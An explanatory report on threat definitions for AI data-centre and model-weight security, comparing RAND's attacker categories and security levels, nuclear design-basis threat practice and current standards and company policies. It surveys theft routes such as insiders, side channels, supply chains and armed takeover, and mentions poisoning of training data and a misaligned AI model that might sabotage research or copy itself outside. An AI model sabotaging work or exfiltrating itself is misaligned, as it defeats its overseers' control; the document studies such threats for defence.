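# Defining the adversaries that AI model-weight and data-centre security must withstand

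## What it means to name the attacker a system must resist

An AI data centre is a site where specialised chips, in the largest cases hundreds of thousands of them, train and run AI models. Anyone who writes security rules for such a site has to decide how strong an attacker it must withstand. A threat definition records that decision by specifying which attackers, with what means and aims, the protected system must resist. Nuclear regulators have a worked-out version called the design-basis threat. AI is much further behind. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards institute NIST, found that established standards for the security of AI data centres were still lacking.

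One such site could face five different attackers. A criminal group probes the network from abroad, hoping to find something it can sell. An employee with a valid badge has taken a bribe to copy files. A foreign intelligence service has spent two years infiltrating a company that supplies the site's equipment. An armed team climbs the fence at night, sent by a government that will deny involvement. A state fires a missile at the building without trying to hide its role.

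Strong passwords and prompt software updates will stop most criminal groups, but not the employee who already has a password. To stop the employee, the operator needs a rule that nobody can copy the files alone. That rule doesn't help if the equipment arrived with a back door in it. Guards might hold off the armed team until the police come, but they can't stop a missile. A claim that a data centre is secure is therefore incomplete until it specifies which of the five attackers the data centre is secure against. Bellovin's lecture slides, *Threat Models*, put two questions at the start of all security design: what are you trying to protect, and against whom?

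*What is security?*, a set of MIT course notes, says a secure system must defend against every possible attack within the scope of its model. An operator who includes bribed employees in that scope fails this standard by stopping only nine out of ten of them. The operator has made no promise about attacks outside the scope.

The five attackers can't quite be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong to show which attackers a site can withstand, because the missile is the most violent of the five but cannot copy a file.

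### What a state might want with the weights

Much of the value on the site is in its model weights, the numbers learned in training that encode what an AI model can do. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled weights out for protection because they embody the computing power, training data and improvements in method that account for nearly all of a model's expense. A rival who wants to rebuild them must pay for all of that again. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and chips to run it on, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). The architecture is no great obstacle, because many staff need to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might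 be able to infer it from the weights.

Model weights run to terabytes, which makes them impossible to pass on by word of mouth and harder than most secrets to smuggle out unnoticed, according to IAPS's think-tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. But they don't stay in one place. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the chips keep weights in fast memory beside the processor while they work, the storage system takes frequent snapshots ("checkpoints") during training, and some companies train a single model across several sites joined by long fibre-optic links. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways a thief gets in. A thief who can take a copy left on a test machine has little reason to attack the best-protected one.

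States have reasons beyond resale value to target these assets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, is mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research. It argues that a model at that stage is valuable more for speeding up the company's own research than for serving customers, and that states have strong incentives to acquire such capabilities or to prevent rivals from having them. A state could stop a rival without copying the model, for example by burning down the data centre. IAPS also considers both motives, naming China and Russia as adversaries who might steal intellectual property or sabotage AI systems that armies, industry and infrastructure depend on. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), another think-tank analysis, counts states among the attackers because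 so much value is concentrated in data centres.

A state might also prefer to alter the model and leave it running. An attacker who slips bad data into training, or changes the weights afterwards, leaves the owner with a model that still works but no longer behaves quite as the owner believes. If a rival relies on that model, altering it could be more useful to the state than starting a fire, because the rival is less likely to notice.

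### Why theft and destruction need different defences

Information security has three standard aims, and stealing, altering and destroying offend against them differently. The definitions in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US federal standard, come from statute. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that the people entitled to it can get at it and use it, reliably and in time. (The statute files the destruction of information under integrity. A bombed data centre is mostly a loss of availability, since good copies of the weights may survive elsewhere while the chips to run them do not.)

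These aims can conflict. *Introduction to Computer Security*, another set of course notes, gives the example of switching a computer off, which preserves confidentiality and integrity but removes availability. A missile strike that destroys a data centre also removes availability, but it leaves the weights there almost impossible to steal, so an owner who cared only about confidentiality would have little reason to worry about it.

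This matters for reading the AI literature because RAND's study covers only confidentiality, meaning theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and sets aside integrity and availability. Its list of 38 attack methods includes bribery, armed break-in and even military takeover, but it leaves out bombing, which is outside the study's scope because it doesn't steal weights. The omission is not a finding that data centres need no protection against bombs.

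To guard against theft, an operator wants few copies of the weights, few people with access to them, and little capacity for data to leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, each enclave inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. The limit works because the files are so large. At an illustrative rate of one million bits a second, a terabyte (eight trillion bits) would take about three months to transfer out.

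To withstand destruction, an operator needs nearly the opposite of what protects against theft: copies in other cities, spare chips and checkpoints to restart from. Extra copies help the weights survive a missile strike, but they also give a bribed employee more places to find them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limit on outgoing data may make training across distant sites infeasible. Power and cooling need protection too, because an attack on either can shut the service down without touching any files. Under Thiergart and colleagues' construction rules, which parts of the US government's specifications for secure rooms apply depends on whether the owner is worried mainly about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage.

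A threat definition that names an attacker but not its aim is incomplete. A foreign state could be patiently trying to steal model weights or trying to destroy the data centre, and the same building layout will not suit both threats.

### Assessment, definition, control, responsibility

Discussions of AI security tend to conflate four things that nuclear security separates more clearly. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, shows how to separate them. The armed team can serve as an example.

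A threat assessment is a judgement about who might attack, what they could do and what they seem to want. It draws on evidence from intelligence agencies, police and armed forces, and might conclude that at least one hostile government trains people for deniable raids. The assessment doesn't oblige anyone to build anything. The threat definition is a decision, based on the assessment, about what the site must withstand, for instance a raid of that kind. The IAEA expects this decision to leave out some of the assessed threats. A security control is a measure such as a wall, a guard post or a two-person rule. Who must provide and pay for the measure is a further decision, and the responsibility could fall to the operator's own guards, the local police or the army.

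Confusing these leads to bad decisions. An operator may remove armed teams from the threat definition, reasoning that none could get through the site's thick wall. The IAEA warns against this and tells states to judge adversaries as if the existing measures weren't there, because once the definition no longer includes the attackers that made the wall necessary, the operator may take the wall down. The opposite mistake is to read in an assessment that a state could strike a data centre and conclude that the company must be able to stop the strike. That conclusion requires first deciding whether the site has to withstand a strike at all, and who would be responsible for ensuring that it does.

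Responsibility for supplying the defences is the item people forget most easily. *Design for Security*, a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture slides on software, separates what needs protection, what the attacker wants and can do, and which mechanisms stop the attacker, but has no entry for who must supply those mechanisms. That omission is harmless for most software, because the developer supplies them all, but it is a serious gap for a building that a foreign army might attack. A rule that a data centre must survive a missile need not mean that an AI company buys air defences. A government could provide them, or the company could keep a second site and accept the loss of the first.

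It can be unclear who is responsible for defending against quieter attacks too. Thiergart and colleagues want staff vetting good enough to withstand the best foreign intelligence services, and they list as an open question whether private companies can do such vetting without government help. The answer would affect only who provides the defence, since the attacker is the same either way.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides from an MIT workshop, Comer and Young (2026) propose starting with the losses an owner cannot accept, rather than with attackers, and working back to the design. They class threat-first thinking as tactics, not strategy. This is a useful corrective, since a list of unacceptable losses would have shown the difference between theft and destruction straight away. But they still name an attacker when they state the problem, which is to secure an AI data centre against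 loss "from Nation-State Threat Actor". An owner can list losses without naming an attacker, but needs to name one to decide how much protection is enough.

### Capability, intent and the need for a ceiling

Bellovin defines a threat as an adversary who is both motivated and capable. The IAEA further separates motivation (money, politics, a grudge or coercion) from intent (to steal, sabotage or embarrass). Capability covers numbers, weapons, skills, tools and inside access.

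The most capable attackers often have no present intent to attack. A major military power has plenty of missiles but, in peacetime, probably no wish to fire them at a data centre. If the threat definition is based on capability alone, every building within range must withstand a missile. If it is based on present intent, it is only as reliable as recent intelligence about what a foreign government wants, and a government can change its mind much faster than an operator can move a data centre.

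The IAEA allows a state to exclude an adversary who lacks motive and intent, but urges caution when that adversary is highly capable. Decision-makers should assess how good their evidence about motive is, record their reasons for the exclusion, and review it when new information arrives. For new facilities, the IAEA says a state may want to design against worse attackers than those in its current assessment, because upgrades after opening can cost more. That advice suits AI data centres because many are under construction.

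RAND's experts scored each method of attack on a combination of whether an attacker could carry it out and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risks. This is sensible for estimating how likely a theft is today. But a low score for a drastic method may mean that the attacker is unwilling to use it, not unable, and a war can quickly make the attacker willing.

However designers weigh intent, they have to decide which attacks to ignore. *The Internet Threat Model*, a section of the book *SSL and TLS*, argues from experience with network protocols that designers who never decide this usually end up in complete deadlock, trying to counter everything. Protocol designers therefore assume that the computers at each end of a connection are secure. Attackers do take over such computers, but designers exclude these attacks because defending against them with the available tools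 is extraordinarily difficult, perhaps impossible.

In nuclear security, the ceiling also determines who is mainly responsible for the response. The IAEA asks each state to set a level of adversary capability above which that responsibility passes from the operator to the state, though the operator may still have to help. The state also needs a contingency plan for threats above that level. Setting the level means balancing cost and disruption against risk, and an AI company is a poor judge of that balance on its own. IAPS points out that private firms are likely to spend too little on security because they do not bear all the harm a breach does to society, including to national security. They would therefore probably set the ceiling too low. A low ceiling is tolerable only if someone has accepted responsibility for the threats above it.

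The fifth attacker differs from the other four because it is a state using armed force openly, which is a military attack. The intelligence service and the armed team are covert state operations because the governments behind them hide or deny their part, even when the team carries rifles. The kind of weapon does not settle where the ceiling should go, because a terrorist group might also manage one of the attacks from a distance that the IAEA tells states to consider, which include drone and missile attacks.

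The highest level of RAND's five-level scale of attackers already includes the highest-priority covert operations of the most capable states. The next step up would be military attack, which is hard to call hypothetical since the strikes on data centres in 2026. Whether a system should have to resist military attack depends on what its operator could do about one and on who would otherwise deal with it.

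## RAND's attacker categories and security levels

People debating how secure an AI company should be often use terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors published in 2024. The SL5 draft standard, for example, takes its name from the report. When the report came out, AI companies had already started publishing policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. These policies often defined each level of security by the attackers a model should be safe from, but they didn't yet specify which measures would stop them.

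General security frameworks offered little help because they had moved from fixed levels to letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts that approach when a breach would mainly hurt the company itself. But when a breach could harm the public, a government needs to know what a company means by claiming to be secure against foreign states, and all companies that make this claim should mean the same thing.

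RAND grades attacks by operational capacity category, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should withstand attacks in the category with the same number.

### Five sizes of attack

An operational capacity category describes the people, time, money and access behind an operation. In shortened form, RAND's definitions run as follows.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Who this includes |
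|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
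| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

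RAND defines each category by its numbers and uses the title only as an illustration. The categories describe operations, so a single intelligence service can appear in two rows. Its routine work is OC4, and RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 such operations a year. At full budget, a hundred OC4 operations cost the same as one OC5 operation, which gives even a rich state a reason to ration OC5 operations. RAND cites a budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations at the US Department of Defense in 2020. An OC5 operation that spent its billion dollars over four years would use about 7 per cent of such a budget each year.

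By definition, each category has all the capacities of the weaker ones, so an operator planning for OC4 should assume that the attackers also have the capacities of an OC3 insider. The rationale is presumably that an intelligence service can bribe an employee or get its own candidate hired.

### Five levels of protection

SL1 describes a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, uses multifactor authentication and keeps its software reasonably up to date. At SL2, the weights stay on guarded servers, never on staff laptops, and outside experts review the defences. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but says they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

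SL3 adds protection against insiders. Employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. At SL4 the operator also builds restrictions into the hardware at the most critical points, including a limit on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps weights that aren't in production use on a completely isolated network, under protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

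In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. Some of the measures still needed development, particularly for models that serve customers, and RAND expected companies to need the national security community's help to put all the measures in place.

RAND's security levels offer weaker assurances towards the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, while an SL4 system can likely thwart only most standard operations by leading institutions. For SL5, RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of the top institutions' highest-priority operations. This standard is deliberately well below resistance to every attack within the threat model, since RAND doubts that anyone could honestly promise more. The definition therefore doesn't establish whether SL5 covers a particular kind of attack by a top state, because that attack may be among the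 minority that SL5 need not stop.

### How expert opinion became a list of defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, six were prominent figures from the security industry, six were government national security personnel specialising in information security, and two were insider-threat specialists. RAND lists no group with expertise in military attack or the physical defence of buildings, though some individuals may have had it.

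With their help, and from published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
- methods that work only on AI systems (5)
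- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
- attacks through suppliers (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

RAND included most vectors because it found a real case in which someone had used them successfully. It also included a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported real cases that were not public.

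The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score represents the chance that a single operation of that size can carry out the attack in the real world. The attack must bring the attacker closer to the weights, but it doesn't have to obtain them on its own. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND judged where opinion centred and published that as the score. It rejected any claim of infeasibility that known cases contradicted.

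A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, if OC1, OC2 and OC3 all score 1 and OC4 scores 2, the defence belongs in SL4, and a company aiming for SL3 can leave it out.

A computer gives off heat, sound and radio waves as it works, and its power use varies with what it is doing. In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures these signals to try to infer a secret that the machine is processing. Many experts think model weights are too large to steal this way, because the signals carry so little information. But a decryption key is tiny, and an attacker who has it may need nothing else from the side channel. RAND cites a CIA operation that used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up the emissions of a cipher machine.

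In RAND's overview of the levels, defences against side-channel attacks first appear at SL4, where the operator protects the weight storage against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that use leaked signals. SL5 adds noise and time delays to disguise the signals, and makes the model respond in a constant time. Under the rule, this placement implies that the experts considered side-channel attacks infeasible for a criminal syndicate or an insider but feasible for an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency.

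RAND's omission of side-channel attacks from SL3 is debatable. It cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room using equipment that cost $3,000, which an OC2 hacker could afford. RAND probably leaves these attacks out because a research demonstration skips the hard parts of a real operation, such as getting close to the right machine unnoticed and knowing what to do with the key. Still, RAND names side-channel attacks as one of two vectors on which opinions differed especially widely, so their absence from SL3 doesn't prove that a company aiming for that level is safe from them.

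Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. RAND thinks many companies may have overlooked them, since a company that worries only about criminals doesn't need to consider them.

Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how measures interact and the need for several layers, and it revised each level through repeated rounds of consultation. The levels are therefore expert judgements informed by a scoring exercise. RAND did not test them by building an SL4 system and having an OC4 team attack it.

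### Armed break-in and military takeover

Two of the seven physical vectors involve force. In an armed break-in, a trained team enters the site and may drug the guards or use violence. The team may try to keep the operation covert. RAND considers this much costlier and riskier than sending someone in with a false story, partly because the training and resources such a team needs make it easier to trace to its sponsor. RAND's example is a modest one from a Chicago data facility, where robbers incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years.

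A military takeover is the seizure of a facility by armed force. In a May 2024 newsletter, RAND gave it as an example from the severe end of its list of attacks. According to RAND, only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations can attempt one, but for them it is "not too difficult", since they have people trained to take much harder targets. They are deterred by the enormous cost and the retaliation that would probably follow. RAND's main example is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND also points to the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and suggests that foreign forces could attack AI models if particular models become strategically important.

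Under the scoring rule, whether an SL5 system must resist a takeover depends on OC5's score for that vector. A score above 1 would bring a defence into SL5, and a score of 1 would keep it out. But a single score combines ability with willingness, so it can't show that a takeover is easy for states to carry out but has severe consequences for them afterwards, as RAND describes.

RAND's measures for SL5 include heavier guarding than at SL4, supervision of everyone who enters, routine inspection of devices, and protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material. These would make a break-in much harder, and heavier guarding might delay soldiers, but nothing in the overview looks designed to defeat an army. RAND also considered only measures that AI organisations can take themselves and left government action out of scope. That excludes military protection, which matters most against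 an army and which a company can't provide.

RAND's list of 38 attack vectors resembles a threat assessment in the IAEA guide's terms, while its definition of SL5 is closer to a threat definition. The list clearly includes military takeover, but the most natural reading of the SL5 definition excludes it, since SL5 need only stop "most" top-priority operations and takeover is an obvious candidate for an exception. RAND never explicitly says whether SL5 covers military force, so readers could cite the list as evidence that it does or the SL5 measures as evidence that it doesn't.

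The list includes takeover but not bombing, because soldiers who hold a building can take the weights out of it. Since RAND considers only theft, a defence can succeed even if the owner loses the data centre. If staff destroy the decryption keys before the soldiers reach them, for example, the soldiers can't read the files and the weights stay confidential. SL5's requirement that there be no alternative way to retrieve lost keys would help in this situation, though a company mainly concerned with keeping its service running would strongly dislike it.

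An open takeover also fits poorly with the rest of the analysis. RAND says that most of its work on states assumes a foreign nation trying to copy the weights secretly, and such an attacker would avoid an open takeover. The Myanmar example instead involves a state acting within its own country. RAND warns that companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically will find protecting their weights significantly harder than its discussion implies.

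### Where the scale breaks down

RAND describes the single scale as a simplification and says that readers should adjust it where the attackers they fear don't match a category. The scale works fairly well for hackers, since more money and more people usually make an operation more dangerous, but less well for comparing different kinds of attacker.

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates, which have skill and money but start outside the company, and disgruntled researchers, who have little of either but can already reach the sensitive systems. RAND groups them because stopping them takes a similar level of investment. It concedes that the measures only partly overlap, so SL3 contains those needed for both. OC3 also includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, although its benchmark of ten information security professionals measures hacking ability but doesn't reflect access to explosives.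 RAND reduces this problem by scoring each attack vector for the category member best at it, so an armed break-in need not score low just because most hackers are unarmed.

A state with a large missile force and mediocre hackers is harder to place, because its ability to steal weights might put it in OC4 or lower, yet it could be a greater threat to the building than any other attacker in the table. Military capacity needs a separate scale, or at least a separate line in the threat definition. Adding an OC6 for military attack wouldn't work, because each category must include the capacities of all those below it. An OC6 attacker would also have to be able to run the best espionage operations in the world, and plenty of states that can hit a building can't do that.

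The budget figures don't help either. RAND points out, in discussing hacking, that the total cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what a state will pay to use it again. Software flaws that might cost an outsider $500,000 to find or buy are cheap for an agency that keeps a stock of them. This is even more true of armed forces. A state pays for its missiles, aircraft and troops over decades and for reasons unrelated to AI, so the additional cost of firing a missile it already has might fit within OC4's $10 million. That doesn't mean an SL4 site should be able to survive a missile strike. The main risk to the attacker is retaliation and perhaps war, which no operation's budget includes.

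The scores are also hard to apply to well-defended sites. RAND asked its experts to imagine the victim as an average technology company with SL1 protection, unless the vector was about beating a specific defence, in which case they assumed that defence was present. This baseline is reasonable for deciding which attacks are worth defending against at all, but a score of 4 against a poorly defended company is little guide to the chances against a site that has spent years preparing. The baseline probably also affects how willing attackers seem to be. Against an average company, a state can nearly always get what it wants by hacking or bribery and has no reason to send soldiers. Each covert route that an operator closes makes force relatively more attractive. RAND partly anticipates this by asking whether the attacker would be willing "when necessary", but experts picturing a poorly defended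 company may have found it hard to imagine force being necessary.

Experts also agreed much less about the feasibility of attacks by OC4 and OC5 than by OC1 to OC3. Their views varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. A score for military takeover by an OC5 attacker therefore falls in the part of the table with the least agreement, both for the attacker category and for the type of attack.

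Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about details of SL3, and disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, in which case SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, in which case SL5 can't provide the protection it is meant to provide. Experts also split on whether at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and on whether to limit outgoing data, a measure the SL5 draft standard relies on heavily. Supporters of the data limit called it cheap and extremely useful, while critics called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

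RAND says its estimates may be too low. Analysts know only about the attacks that someone has discovered and disclosed, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason not to read the scores as upper limits. It also makes the top of the scale very difficult to check, since the people with the best evidence mostly can't share it.

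The scale is still useful. For theft by stealth, OC4 and OC5 are far more informative than "nation-state attacker", because they separate the operations an intelligence agency runs every week from the few on which it would spend a billion dollars. An AI company can reasonably aim to stop the weekly operations first.

### From weights to know-how, and from theft to sabotage

RAND has since applied the same attacker scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions of OC1 to OC5 and examines what it would take to keep those attackers from stealing such insights. They are valuable because better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power AI needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly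 halved every eight months as algorithms improved, according to research on language models that RAND cites. Stolen weights provide one finished model, whereas a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply a better training method to every model that follows.

Insights are also harder to contain, because someone can explain a valuable idea in a few sentences, while weights fill terabytes. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent such leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, including employees coaxed into careless talk, people reading over a researcher's shoulder, and staff leaving for other jobs.

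They matched these to five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and renamed the older levels WSL1 to WSL5 to avoid confusion. The insight levels supplement the protection of weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many leading companies may already follow. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the knowledge they need. By ISL4 and ISL5, this could mean isolated buildings shielded against leaked signals, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some companies may decide that this is too burdensome and choose a lower level for insights than for weights, such as ISL2 with WSL4.

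RAND does not say which choice is right. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protection a given insight would probably need against a given class of attacker, and leave the organisation to decide which insights deserve it. RAND also said in its 2024 report that its levels do not in themselves imply what security outcomes a company must achieve, so anyone who writes SL5 into a regulation is making a decision that RAND left open.

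The 2026 study also showed a limit to matching defences to attackers' strength. Its experts judged several attack vectors feasible for every category, down to the amateur with $1,000, because these vectors depend on the defender's mistakes. A password left in a public file, for example, is as useful to a hobbyist as to an intelligence agency.

The scores in the two studies are not directly comparable. In 2024, experts answered on a five-point scale. In 2026, RAND asked 20 participants for yes-or-no judgements on feasibility and converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a middling score may reflect disagreement among participants more than it reflects a moderate chance of success. Armed break-in and military takeover both remain on the list of attack vectors. The scope is still limited to confidentiality, with integrity and availability considered only where they affect it, and the 44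 vectors do not include bombing.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, extends SL5 beyond theft to malicious modification and sabotage. It proposes a US national programme to protect strategic AI systems from all three. The government would own new data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, and private partners would help run them. The Department of Defense would help with physical security. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as an exercise, using physical intrusion as well as hacking.

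This plan addresses what the state should contribute, which the 2024 report set aside. It is less clear about which attacks the state would defend against. Nevo reprints the 2024 list of attack vectors to show what threatens AI systems, but RAND compiled that list to cover weight theft, so it has no entry for sabotage by arson, cutting the power or an air strike. SL5 therefore has two meanings. In the 2024 report it means protection against the best-resourced thieves. Nevo's proposal extends it to attackers who want to damage the system, but doesn't list how they might do it. A company that claims to meet SL5, or a government that demands it, needs to specify which meaning it intends.

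## The attackers that current AI standards and company policies cover

RAND's definition of SL5 sets a goal and outlines the measures, but it isn't detailed enough to construct a building from. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is writing the detailed rules, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the first version. A workshop that NIST (2026) held in July covered the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for a data-centre standard from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies that train the largest models follow policies they wrote themselves and, in Europe, can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

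All of these standards and policies rest on some idea of who the attacker is, but few set it out in one place. Rule-writers can leave an attacker out in three ways. They can state that the attacker is out of scope (exclusion by statement), never mention the attacker (exclusion by silence), or define attackers so broadly that almost anyone fits but require only measures that would stop some of them (exclusion by choice of controls). An example of the third would be a standard that is meant to protect against "nation-state attackers" but consists entirely of password rules, which would not keep out a nation state's army.

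How a document excludes an attacker matters because somebody else may have to deal with that attacker. A stated exclusion at least tells a government that the company won't defend against it. If the document doesn't mention the attacker, the company can assume that the army will stop a strike, while the army doesn't know the data centre exists. Exclusion by choice of controls is the hardest to spot, since a reader who checks only the threat definition will believe that the standard covers the attacker.

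The table compares six documents. Two are versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The 2025 version was the last before a major rewrite, and the 2026 version took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its duties under several AI laws.

| Document | Named adversaries | Stated exclusions | Security aims | Physical attack |
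|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues | Top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable institutions; insiders; misaligned AI models | No attacker | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Covers intrusion; no mention of armed assault or bombardment |
| NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson | Criminals, industrial spies, state-sponsored actors, insiders | Parts of the site: perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain, personnel | No formal list; theft, tampering and loss of service all appear | Left to a separate initiative |
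| EU Code, European Commission | Each provider names its own, including insiders | Up to each provider | Mainly keeping unreleased weights secret and training data untampered | Depends on the provider's goal; includes checks on physical access |
| 2025 policy, Anthropic (ASL-3 security) | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, untargeted state hacking | States that target the company; about ten non-state groups with state-level means | Confidentiality of weights | Outside the scope if a state targets the company |
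| 2026 policy, Anthropic | In its advice to the industry, attackers up to top-tier states | In the same advice, actors bound by a credible safety regime | Confidentiality and integrity of weights | No mention in the security advice |
| Governance framework, OpenAI | None in its security goals | None in its security goals | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | No mention in its security goals |

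### Whether SL5 includes an army

Thiergart and colleagues take their main attacker directly from RAND's OC5, with its 1,000 experts and budget of up to $1 billion, but they aim to protect more than RAND did. Besides the models that a company judges to need SL5, their list of critical assets includes research and software that would help a rival build similar models. It also includes a model's inputs and outputs, because an attacker could poison the inputs or train a copy of the model on the outputs.

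All of these must stay confidential, unaltered and available. Requiring availability goes beyond RAND's 2024 study, which set it aside, and fits the authors' concern that a state may want to stop a rival's research as well as steal it.

The attack vectors they list are insiders, supply-chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side-channel attacks and inputs designed to subvert an AI model. They also count a misaligned AI model (one that pursues aims its developer never intended) as an insider, since it might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Physical intrusion is the closest item on the list to a violent attack. It plainly covers an armed team that breaks in, but it would be a stretch to read it as covering a missile strike.

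The SL5 draft contains no controls against military attack, such as armed assault or bombardment, but does not expressly exclude it from scope. The open questions at the end do not mention it either, although those on physical security are detailed enough to include how much radio signal a shielded equipment rack should block.

The draft arguably still covers military attack, because availability is an explicit aim, the attackers have state-level infrastructure, and any state that could mount a billion-dollar operation has an army. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page describing the project, sets the goal of withstanding "operations from the most capable nation-state actors" and includes physical security, so taken literally it covers an air strike.

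SL5 probably doesn't cover missile attacks. Both RAND and the task force single out the institutions that are best at hacking, which aren't necessarily those with the best air forces, and they measure an operation by its experts and budget. Every attack vector they list is a way to get into a system or to get something out of it. They probably had spies and saboteurs in mind, and either didn't think about missiles or saw no reason to mention them. But a government that writes "SL5" into a contract can't rely on a guess about what they meant.

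### Rules for rooms that hold secrets

The draft's building requirements are more revealing than its threat definition. Thiergart and colleagues start from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US government's rules for rooms in which officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. All equipment on the SL5 network must sit inside a "Red Zone" built to those rules. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that dampens sound, so that nobody outside can overhear a conversation. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and then they must not open. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and filters on the power supply stop an eavesdropper from learning anything from the electricity the machines draw. Nobody may bring in a wireless device.

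Alarms cover every entry point. Someone must respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. The draft doesn't specify who responds or what they should be able to fight off. Cables that carry traffic from the weight enclaves out of the zone run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the government's rule.

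These rules are meant to stop secret information from getting out. Some would also slow a break-in, but the draft describes the walls in terms of gaps and sound, without giving a figure for the force they should withstand.

How much of Directive 705 applies depends on whether a company is concerned only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also about sabotage, misbehaving AI and theft of research ideas. But the draft doesn't specify which rules apply to which threat, so a company that fears sabotage can't tell from it what to build. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the directive itself may need updating, with extra rules for AI sites. They let the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building instead of a government inspector, and they list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. A company could therefore choose the narrower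 set of threats, build for it and approve the result itself.

The rest of the draft consists of 43 controls from a NIST catalogue that high-security organisations commonly use, with added guidance for SL5. Only three belong to the catalogue's physical and environmental family:

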